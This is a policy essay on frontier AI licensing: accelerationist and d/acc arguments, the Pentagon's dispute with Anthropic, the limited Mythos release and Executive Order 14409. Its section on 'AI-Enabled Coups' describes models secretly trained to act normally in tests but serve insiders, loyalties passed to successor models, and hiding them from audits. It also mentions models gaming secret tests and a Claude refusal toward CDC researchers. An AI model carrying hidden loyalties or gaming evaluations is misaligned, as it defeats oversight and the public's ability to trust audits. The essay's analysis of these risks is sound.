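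The episode supports the accelerationists on several points. The export controls did not keep strong encryption from foreigners, they burdened American companies, and online commerce came to depend on the encryption that officials had tried to contain. The controls also weakened security after their repeal, because software still supported the weak export-grade keys. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force many websites to fall back on those keys.

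But encryption is mainly a defensive technology. A criminal who encrypts his messages makes police work harder, but encryption doesn't help him break into anyone's computer. A frontier model can find security holes for an attacker as readily as for a defender. PGP was also a small program that anyone could copy, so the comparison fits published weights better than Mythos 5.

### The cost of delay and the race with China

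Andreessen expects AI to prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and friendly fire. His harshest charge is that deaths a suppressed AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". Another LessWrong contributor explains in *what is up with e/acc* that people in the movement liken slowing AI to banning penicillin. The comparison assumes that a rogue AI is so unlikely that the expected deaths from one are far fewer than the lives AI would save.

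Andreessen defends that assumption. In his June essay he calls the fear of a murderous AI a category error, because software is not alive and has no goals, and he complains that the doomers offer no testable hypothesis. The AI-driven cyberattacks of summer 2026 have weakened this part of his case. Systems that attack outside targets during a test are dangerous whether or not they are alive, and people can observe and count such incidents. He has always conceded the danger of deliberate misuse, writing that there is "no question" AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do bad things. His answer is to enforce existing laws against those acts and to use AI for cyberdefence and biological defence.

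The number of lives lost to a government review of a model depends on what else delays the model's benefits. If a model helps to discover a drug that then spends years in clinical trials, a month's review matters less than it would for software that hospitals could use the same day. Delays also don't necessarily accumulate from one model to the next, since a developer can train its next model while officials examine the last one. This reasoning doesn't extend to an agency that takes a year or refuses approval without giving reasons.

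Verdon extends the argument to the distant future, telling Fridman that people have a responsibility to the far larger population that an expanding civilisation could support. In 2003, the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same premise, arguing that if the future is that large, a small reduction in the risk of losing it is worth a very long delay. Verdon's argument therefore also depends on the claim that stopping is likely to be fatal or permanent. He does present the choice that way, saying that civilisations "grow or die", but a month's review would not obviously amount to either.

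Andreessen regards a Chinese victory in AI as the greatest risk. He argues that China's government sees AI as a way to control its population and intends to export that system. A licensing requirement would slow American companies but not Chinese ones. He proposes adopting Ronald Reagan's Cold War policy of "We win, they lose."

A short review would do little harm to a country that is well ahead in AI but a lot to one that is level with its rivals. But if the United States withholds a model from the public, its own agencies can still use it, and a Chinese laboratory loses the chance to study and imitate it. Andreessen wants both American dominance and the spread of open-source AI without any regulatory barrier, yet open-source release gives rivals much of what that dominance requires. Verdon answers that America's advantage lies in its variety and adaptability, which secrecy would destroy.

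Andreessen wants companies, scientists and governments to work "in concert" against China, while Verdon wants them kept apart. A government that believes it is in a race for dominance will want a say in who gets the best models.

### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, shares the accelerationists' fear of centralisation but not their confidence about the danger. In his November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", he named his position d/acc, where the *d* stands for several words, chiefly "defensive" and "decentralised". In April 2026 he debated Verdon on a podcast run by Andreessen's investment firm (a16z, *Who Controls AI Acceleration?*, 2026). The a16z crypto show's programme notes, *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, define d/acc as more careful acceleration that avoids both concentrated power and loss of control.

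Buterin thinks some technologies help defenders more than attackers, and that people should speed up those in particular. His examples include vaccines, air filtering, secure software and tools for checking information. If such defences work, a society needs less protection from a central authority, so it can remain open without being helpless. Andreessen also wants AI for defence, but he would build everything else at full speed too. Buterin regards superintelligent AI as a serious threat to human life and is willing to slow its development.

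In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he recommended legal liability first. If stronger measures became necessary, he suggested building AI chips that run only while they receive weekly signatures from several international bodies. In an emergency, those bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two. Each signature would work for every chip or for none, so officials could not exempt their friends. This directly answers the accelerationists' complaint about favouritism, but it gives those bodies the power to stop everyone, and Verdon's argument about corrupted central nodes applies just as strongly to that power.

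Defensive and offensive uses are also hard to tell apart. A model that finds software flaws for programmers to repair will find the same flaws for attackers, so anyone setting a policy of accelerating defence has to decide who gets the model first.

### The charge of self-interest

Critics reply that without a gatekeeper, power stays with the companies that can afford to train frontier models and their financiers, rather than passing to the public. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay, noticed that Andreessen questions everyone's motives but his own. Andreessen writes that people paid to warn about AI are probably Bootleggers, but Jacobs observes that Andreessen gets richer the more AI succeeds. The technology newsletter Disconnect noted that his firm had been one of the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency before it took up AI. Verdon also has a stake.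 When Reason interviewed him, Extropic had raised about $14 million to build AI chips, and his philosophy recommends that individuals own AI hardware.

None of this refutes the arguments, just as the salaries of safety researchers don't refute theirs. But the critics also make a claim about where power goes, which Andreessen answers. He writes that the owner of a technology makes the most money by selling it to everyone, as happened with cars and mobile phones. In the manifesto he cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that innovators keep only about 2% of the value their technologies create.

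Nordhaus's figure is about money and is little evidence about control, since users can receive nearly all the value of a service and still depend on the firm that runs it. Anthropic also chose to limit access to Mythos, which is a counterexample to the claim that sellers always want the widest market. Developers may have even less incentive to sell their best model if they can gain more by using it to build the next one. Verdon sees the problem, which is why he insists on open models and cheap hardware. Andreessen's plan would only remove the gatekeeper, leaving users to rely on competition among a handful of companies.

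### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple inequality shows how people who agree about the danger can disagree about the gate. Suppose that a gate means any rule that makes a release depend on official consent. It is worth having if

*p* × *H* × *r* > *D* + *q* × *A*.

On the left, *p* is the chance of serious misuse without the gate, *H* is the harm that misuse would do, and *r* is the share of that harm the gate prevents. On the right, *D* is the loss caused by delay, *q* is the chance that somebody abuses the gate, and *A* is the harm that abuse would do. The numbers below are invented.

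| | *p* | *H* | *r* | *D* | *q* | *A* | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent, well-guarded gate | 0.1 | 1000 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.02 | 1000 | 50 | 30 |
| Leaky gate, easily abused | 0.1 | 1000 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 1000 | 10 | 110 |

In both rows, the danger is a one-in-ten chance of a harm of 1000. The gate's benefits outweigh its drawbacks by 50 to 30 in the first row and fall short by 10 to 110 in the second, only because the assumptions about the officials differ. Even the better gate stops being worthwhile if the chance of abuse rises from 2% to more than 4%.

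The arguments about variation and delay are meant to show that *D* is large, and those about domination and cartels concern *q* and *A*. Verdon and Andreessen would also dispute *p*, at least for an AI that acts on its own, but they could oppose the gate without disputing it.

The formula compares the gate only with doing nothing, when the real alternatives include liability, audits and better defences. It treats the quantities as independent, but a stricter gate may prevent more harm and also be more tempting to abuse, and it may change *p* by driving developers abroad. The formula also measures a pandemic and a tyranny on the same scale and ignores who suffers from each. Averaging hides the difference between losses that people can recover from and losses that they cannot, and each side believes the other is risking an irrecoverable loss.

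## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the fear of exclusive state access

Months before the government restricted access to Fable 5, it fought Anthropic over the military's use of Claude, the company's general-purpose model. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude without Anthropic's limits. The dispute bears on licensing because the government that would decide who may use frontier models is also a customer for them.

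### From "all lawful uses" to a blacklist

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use it for offensive cyber operations and to analyse foreign intelligence. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts what followed, most of which neither side disputed.

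In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. American agencies can, for example, buy location data from brokers that police would need a warrant to demand from a phone company. AI could combine such records into a profile of almost anyone, which may be lawful only because legislators have not yet considered it.

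Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that a supplier should not hold a veto over the military. The concern is reasonable because voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei. Amodei agreed that the government makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

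Anthropic refused. On 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even if it had nothing to do with defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo that Under Secretary Emil Michael had written the day before.

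### Two statutes, two rulings

Hegseth had invoked two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The first law, Section 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled that an open dispute over contract terms did not fit that description. She also found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it.

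Much of Lin's reasoning concerned the government's conduct. The Pentagon first claimed that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, but the company has no access to a model once the military has installed it. The government later relied on the risk of a sabotaged update instead. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Lin struck down the designation and issued a permanent injunction, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

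The second law, Section 4713, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. On 25 September, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, even if the company's intentions were good.

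The courts also read the same incidents differently. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority cited evidence of two incidents, one in which Claude would not answer questions from a federal agency's researchers and another in which Anthropic raised objections to a military operation. Lin noted that the agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial model, and that Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon that he did not object to the operation.

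Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the hostile acts listed beside it, because otherwise the government could blacklist any contractor that enforced unwelcome terms. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that the ruling might even cover a software supplier that can cut off a customer for not paying. At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer had described a much milder remedy, which was for the government simply not to buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

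The surviving designation covers the Pentagon and contractors' work for it, but not the whole federal government. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described the Pentagon's plans to complete its withdrawal. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had announced no decision when he wrote on 20 November.

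### The terms that other developers accepted

In January Hegseth had ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI says its contracts rule out using its AI for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, and for high-stakes automated decisions.

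These limits look much like Anthropic's. But the contract language OpenAI published in February allowed all lawful purposes, and it barred using AI to independently direct autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. The Pentagon can change its own policy. Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater", though as a competitor he was not a neutral judge.

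Axios reported in February that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work. Google reportedly agreed in April to allow use of its AI for "any lawful government purpose". Its contract reportedly discourages domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations. Under such terms, the limits on use depend largely on how the government's own lawyers interpret the law.

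### Which accelerationist allies took sides

Most of the market-minded groups that filed briefs in the case supported Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a joint brief from the Foundation for American Innovation, the Institute for Progress, the Roots of Progress, the venture capital firm Fifty Years and Dean Ball, among others. Ball had publicly called Hegseth's order attempted corporate murder. The libertarian Cato Institute joined a separate brief with civil liberties groups, and TechNet and three other technology trade associations filed another.

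The docket lists only one brief supporting the Pentagon before the September ruling, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. The institute later opposed a rehearing, and Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, reported that it cited Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI. Outside court, Palmer Luckey, founder of the arms maker Anduril, argued on X that elected leaders rather than corporate executives should regulate the military. The docket lists no brief from Andreessen's firm, which has invested in Anduril, or from Guillaume Verdon, but that is not evidence of either's position.

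People who want fast AI development can side with either Anthropic or the Pentagon. Those who distrust central control have reason to object when officials punish a company for its contract terms, while those who mainly want the United States to beat China may object more to a company that withholds a capability from the armed forces.

### A regulator that is also a customer

The designation restricted government purchases but did not stop the public from using Claude. Even so, Anthropic told the California court that enforcing all the February and March orders would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. A licensing authority could threaten nearly all of a developer's revenue. An official who wanted a model without limits could delay the licence until the developer changed its terms, perhaps without needing to put the demand in writing.

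The roles already overlap. The National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department, runs voluntary tests of new models under the executive order of June 2026. Press reports cited in Lin's ruling said the NSA had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos in April.

Congress has dealt with a similar conflict before. The Atomic Energy Commission made nuclear weapons and promoted nuclear power while also licensing reactors. In 1974 Congress split it up and gave the licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A licensing body for AI could likewise be separate from the agencies that use the models.

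Separation may not be enough if a president can pressure every agency at once. The day after Trump's order against Anthropic, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which is formally independent, refused a request to authorise a Claude model for its own use. Choosing office software is a much smaller matter than refusing a licence, but the commission's quick compliance is a reason to give an AI regulator fixed terms of office and published criteria.

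### How AI could remove the need for accomplices

The fullest safety argument against centralisation comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) begins with the fact that nobody seizes a country alone. A plotter needs soldiers to obey and officials to keep the state running, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991, for example, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. The paper argues that AI systems better than the best human experts could remove this protection in three ways.

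A leader could replace people with AI systems that obey only that leader. If robots and software did the work of an army, a president would no longer need to persuade soldiers to fire on a crowd. The replacement could begin for ordinary reasons, such as saving money or keeping up with a rival power. It would become dangerous if the systems followed even illegal orders from the top.

The head of an AI company, or a few employees, could also build secret loyalties into a model by training it to behave normally in tests but serve their interests later. If the military and civil service then adopted the model, the plotters would have agents in both. AI systems that help build their successors might pass the loyalty on, so an audit of only the newest model could miss where the loyalty came from.

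The third danger is exclusive access. A few officials or executives might control the equivalent of millions of expert strategists, hackers and weapons designers while everyone else had much weaker AI. They could discredit opponents, break into military computers or design new weapons, and nobody outside the group would be able to detect or resist them. The gap could widen quickly if the leading project used its AI to automate its research. Exclusive access makes the other two dangers worse, because a group with far better AI could hide an AI system's loyalty from outsiders' tools.

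Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with a coup, even if the company's own leaders ask. They also recommend that developers audit models for secret loyalties, keep records of internal use, secure their systems so that senior staff cannot bypass the rules, and share their strongest capabilities with several independent groups. They want governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier, forbid its use for partisan ends, and make sure that no single person commands enough of it to stage a coup.

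The Pentagon's stated fear of a sabotaged Claude update resembles the fear of secret loyalties. But the risk of sabotage applies to every supplier, and Lin recorded that the military and its cloud providers already test each Claude model before use. Removing Anthropic also leaves the armed forces with fewer independent suppliers. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of Section 4713, the government may exclude a supplier because it trains a model to refuse certain orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* proposes such training as one of its main safeguards. Seventeen former national security officials asked for a rehearing and warned that no company can promise safe products if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

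But the coup argument depends on capabilities that nobody has demonstrated. Models in 2026 can find and exploit software flaws, but they cannot replace an army, and Amodei objected to autonomous weapons because Claude was not good enough. Anthropic's contractual limits would also do little to stop a government set on a coup, because the company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means to enforce them. Training a model to refuse is stronger protection, but whoever holds the weights may be able to train the refusal away.

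### One Western project or several

Some strategists want the United States to merge its leading AI companies into one state-led effort, modelled on the Manhattan Project. In November 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended such a programme to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the idea in terms of racing, security and concentration of power.

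A merger would end the race among Western companies, which might leave more time for safety work, but it might also alarm China into moving faster. Pooling chips and staff might increase the Western lead, but the loss of competition might slow progress. It is also unclear whether a single project would be more secure, since intelligence agencies could protect it but it would be a more valuable target for spies.

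A merger's effect on power is clearer. It would remove most of the checks that exist while several companies compete. Competing companies have a reason to sell their models widely, each can expose another's misconduct, and the government and the companies can check each other. Forethought therefore tentatively opposes a merger, but suggests that making either arrangement safer may be more useful than arguing over which to choose.

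Several projects also mean several leaders who might attempt a coup. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each project's leader has an independent 2% chance of trying. If there is only one project and nobody can resist it, the risk of a successful coup is 2%. With five projects, the chance that at least one leader tries is 1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup>, or about 9.6%. If the others stop nine attempts out of ten, the risk of success falls to about 1%, but if they stop only half, it is nearly 5%. In this example, competition is safer only if rivals can stop more than about four attempts in five, which is unlikely once one project is far ahead.

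### Access for legislatures, courts and auditors

Licensing does not have to produce exclusive access. Refusing to license a public release does not determine who else may use the model. If the law does not address this, the developer's staff keep access and government agencies can ask for it, which is the outcome Howard feared in 2023. But a statute could require that whenever an agency uses a model that is unavailable to the public, certain overseers also get access. These might include the technical staff of Congress, inspectors general, advisers to the courts, and independent auditors with security clearances.

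Such access would have to be independent of the agency under scrutiny. When Senate staff investigated the CIA's torture of prisoners, they worked on a computer network the CIA had provided. In 2014 the agency's inspector general found that CIA employees had improperly searched it. An overseer who examines an agency's AI on the agency's own computers would be vulnerable to the same kind of search. Congress would need its own computing power and experts, and a similarly capable model to check the answers it gets.

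Courts are a less certain safeguard. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in a war. It later accepted that the government could act first and hear Anthropic's objections afterwards. Judges might defer in the same way to a licence refusal on security grounds, so a right of appeal would not protect developers much unless the statute required courts to examine the evidence.

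Giving overseers access also creates risks. Each additional copy of a dangerous model is another that thieves might steal, and members of Congress leak information. Access through a secure service would reduce the risk of theft, but whoever ran the service could interfere with it. Neither form of access would satisfy Verdon, who shares the fear of a state monopoly but wants individuals to own capable AI.

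### Concentration in private hands

*AI-Enabled Coups* treats the leaders of AI companies as possible plotters alongside heads of state. Executives answer to boards and investors rather than voters. They are better placed than officials to insert a secret loyalty into a model because they control its training. They may also know what a new model can do months before anyone outside the company does.

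Anthropic already controls some of the government's access to its models. In December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that American public-sector security teams had to pass the company's verification programme before they could use Mythos 5.2. Such checks may be justified, but neither voters nor a legislature chose the people who carry them out.

A state already has an army and police, while a company would have to gain control of armed force or build its own. For now, that makes it more dangerous for a government to have exclusive access than for a company. That could change if one developer automated its research and pulled far ahead of the others. Only a government is likely to have the legal power to inspect such a company against its will, so keeping the state away from frontier models altogether would remove one of the few checks on their owners.

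## The limit on Mythos and the June 2026 executive order

Anthropic alone decided who could use Mythos first. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, that would use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage.

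Mythos Preview is an earlier model than Mythos 5, though some accounts confuse the two. According to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), Mythos 5 replaced the Preview for Glasswing's members on 9 June, three days before the Commerce Department's order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The White House's intervention in April concerned only the Preview.

Within a few weeks, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video-processing code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. These figures come from Anthropic, which had a commercial reason to advertise its model's power. But Anthropic also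 reported that maintainers had patched the flaws it described in detail, which outsiders can check.

Limiting access was meant to give defenders a head start. After someone finds a flaw, the software's owner still has to write a fix and get users to install it. Attackers who get the same model on the same day may exploit the flaw first. The head start is temporary because other developers are catching up. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many of them would have comparable models within six to twelve months.

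Anthropic suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually take over the work. In October, Anthropic instead moved Glasswing's members into its own Cyber Verification Program, which has three levels of access and requires security teams to apply to the company.

### The White House's objection

By late April about 50 organisations had access to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic wanted to add about 70 more. The White House opposed the plan, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, which cites an anonymous official who spoke to Bloomberg. Some commentators called the objection an order and others called it a request, while Anthropic spoke of "collaborative conversations" about admitting more companies.

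Officials gave two reasons. The first was that the model's hacking ability might reach the wrong people. With 120 organisations instead of 50, there would be more employees who might misuse the model and more accounts that hackers could steal and use until somebody noticed. Refusing access also created a security risk, because the 70 companies had to keep searching for their own flaws with weaker tools.

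The second reason was computing power. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that David Sacks and other officials believed Anthropic had less than its competitors and worried that more customers would leave too little for the government. Anthropic replied in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that "Compute is not a constraint". Either way, the government was acting on this concern as a customer, not as a regulator. A safety agency would be misusing its power if it refused a release so that other agencies would get better service.

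In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) raised a possible third motive. The European Union was pressing Anthropic to give access to important European firms, and he asked whether the White House was refusing because it was annoyed with the Europeans. He had no evidence for this.

In Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, Shakeel Hashim points out that the White House had no specific authority to block the expansion, and that Anthropic could in theory have ignored it. But the Pentagon's blacklisting was still in the courts, and the company could not risk making its relations with the government worse. The White House was also reportedly preparing guidance that would let agencies use Mythos despite the blacklist, so Anthropic had much more to lose than 70 customers. Anthropic had also said publicly that the model was too dangerous for general sale,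 which made it awkward to insist on spreading it faster.

The limit lasted about five weeks. On 2 June, after what it described as close collaboration with the government and others, Anthropic announced that it was extending access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, about twice as many as the White House had turned down. Anthropic did not say in the announcement what had changed. Either a lot of new computing capacity had become available since April, or the shortage had not been the deciding reason for turning down the 70 companies.

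### Reactions to the refusal

Hashim supported government oversight of Mythos but objected to how it was done, saying officials had no law to apply and no threshold for when to act. He blamed legislators who had ignored years of proposals, and warned Trump's supporters that they would dislike a Democratic president having the same discretion.

Mowshowitz went further in supporting prior restraint. He thought it would be good, and perhaps already necessary, if it applied only to the largest models from the leading laboratories and followed formal procedures that officials would find hard to abuse. He expected the administration to build something worse. He argued that unwritten rules stop companies from planning and invite corruption. Even a good system would have drawbacks, he wrote, such as delaying benefits to the public, giving well-connected firms early access, and making foreign customers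 reluctant to depend on American models.

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours rapid technological progress, reached a similar verdict from the other side. In Mowshowitz's summary, Chilson thought this refusal did little harm but set a bad precedent. Informal decisions can be worse than formal regulation because they favour insiders who know whom to call. This objection does not depend on how dangerous Mythos was, since someone who accepted everything Anthropic claimed about the model could still object to a system in which the outcome depends on a company's relations with the White House.

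The refusal affected companies unequally. Kahn (2026) observed in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Mythos, according to tests by OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute. OpenAI offered it through a less restrictive programme, yet the government did not examine that programme's growth as closely. The company with the worse relationship with the government was treated more strictly, which fits Chilson's argument but does not prove favouritism, since officials may have thought the remaining difference in capability important.

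Dean Ball called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". The description fits because Anthropic needed consent in practice, although the requirement covered one model and lasted only a few weeks.

These critics agreed that Congress should act, but not on what it should do. Hashim and Mowshowitz wanted clear rules under which the government could control a dangerous release. One of Chilson's colleagues at the Abundance Institute also asked Congress for a national framework, but rejected government approval before release. He thought it would slow deployment and give power to regulators at the expense of innovators. He described such approval as the British system, repeating a mistake in the New York Times. Mowshowitz corrected him, explaining that Britain's institute tests models before release but developers take part voluntarily.

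### The comparison with drug approval

On 4 May the New York Times reported that the White House was considering vetting all frontier models before release. According to the excerpt in Slashdot's *White House Considers Vetting AI Models Before They Are Released* (2026), some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not to have the power to block them. They wanted to avoid blame for a devastating AI-driven cyberattack and to find out whether new models would be useful to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

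A day later CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI. Mowshowitz thought CAISI was the obvious body to run any review. Its tests had so far carried no consequences and had not noticeably slowed releases.

On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, went much further, telling Fox Business that the White House was studying an order under which developers would release future models only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Gary Marcus had asked the Senate in 2023 for a review like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under such a system the developer must prove that its product is safe, and the product stays off the market while the agency decides.

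Like drugs, AI models can hurt many people before anyone notices the danger. But a drug company tests a specific dose for a specific disease, while a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses to test. Review time is also a problem, since the FDA aims to decide on an ordinary application for a new drug in roughly ten months. If Leicht's estimate of a nine-month lag is right, the capability would often spread before a review of that length ended.

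Free-market critics attacked the idea on other grounds. Two days after Hassett's interview, *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026) argued that mandatory vetting would add little security and damage innovation and competition. The Cato Institute (2026) warned in July that an FDA for AI would probably punish companies that were out of political favour. Anthropic's experience with the Pentagon made that warning more credible than it would have been a year earlier.

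The White House retreated the same evening. Its chief of staff, Susie Wiles, wrote on X that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers", according to Bloomberg Government's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026). A requirement that applied equally to everyone would not necessarily pick winners, but a company whose model was approved even slightly late could lose customers to a rival that was already selling.

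Safety advocates welcomed the prospect of testing. On 11 May, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) praised the reported plan in its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) and asked for structured oversight to replace the voluntary system led by developers. A week later, Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and more than 60 other Trump allies signed a letter asking for stronger measures. Bannon told Axios that it called for "mandatory testing and government approval" (*60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release*, 2026). A poll for the Future of Life Institute found that 87% of Republican voters wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security. The institute campaigns for such powers, which is a reason for some caution about the exact figure.

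### The cancelled signing

Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May, with technology executives beside him. The order would have set up voluntary testing of the most advanced models, and Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated their support. Trump called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand, saying that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*).

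Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had all spoken to Trump in the preceding hours. Sacks had attended briefings on the order that week and had reportedly indicated he would not oppose it. According to Kahn, who cites Politico, he then told Trump that voluntary vetting would become a de facto licensing regime and slow releases. He also feared that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. An unnamed source in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) called the order "just something doomers wanted".

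Sacks and Hashim both feared what the next president might do. Hashim concluded that Congress should set legal limits on the government's power, while Sacks concluded that the government should not create a testing system at all. Sacks's argument has some force because a voluntary test can become hard to refuse without any change in the law. Once most leading developers take part, a company that stays out looks reckless, and if hackers later use its model, it will have to explain why it declined. But the April refusal had already shown that the White House could restrain a release without a testing system, so not creating one would not have removed the danger.

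Some objections were more practical. People in the industry asked whether a long government review would stop them from sharing a model with allied countries that wanted to run their own tests. They also questioned the leading role of the Treasury, which had little obvious expertise in software flaws. The agencies were also fighting over evaluation, which the Commerce Department wanted to keep at CAISI and the intelligence agencies wanted for themselves.

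### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump signed a revised version without a ceremony on 2 June, the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), opens with a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", and much of it concerns the government's own defences.

Section 2 gives agencies 30 days to start strengthening federal computer systems and to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. It also creates a voluntary clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, in which companies and agencies can coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. Lawfare described this kind of defence as about the least controversial response a government can make to a new threat. Section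 4 creates no new crime, but it tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

The dispute over permission concerns Section 3, which applies to any "covered frontier model". Only advanced cyber capabilities qualify a model as covered, so one that could help somebody design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would be exempt from the section. This scope is much narrower than that of the 2023 licensing proposals, which also covered biological weapons and loss of human control.

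Section 3 gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to create a classified testing process and set the capability threshold, which the section does not define. The director of the NSA then decides whether a particular model crosses it, after consulting other officials. The intelligence side had thus won most of the argument over who should test models. The order does not mention CAISI, although CAISI's parent agency has a consulting role through the Secretary of Commerce.

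There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A published hacking test could help attackers, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. But secrecy also makes errors and favouritism harder to detect. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) concluded that participating developers can do little to challenge a designation, because the record is classified and the order sets no standard for making one.

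Under the voluntary framework in Section 3, a developer can ask whether a model in development counts as a covered frontier model. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". It can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can improve the security of critical infrastructure.

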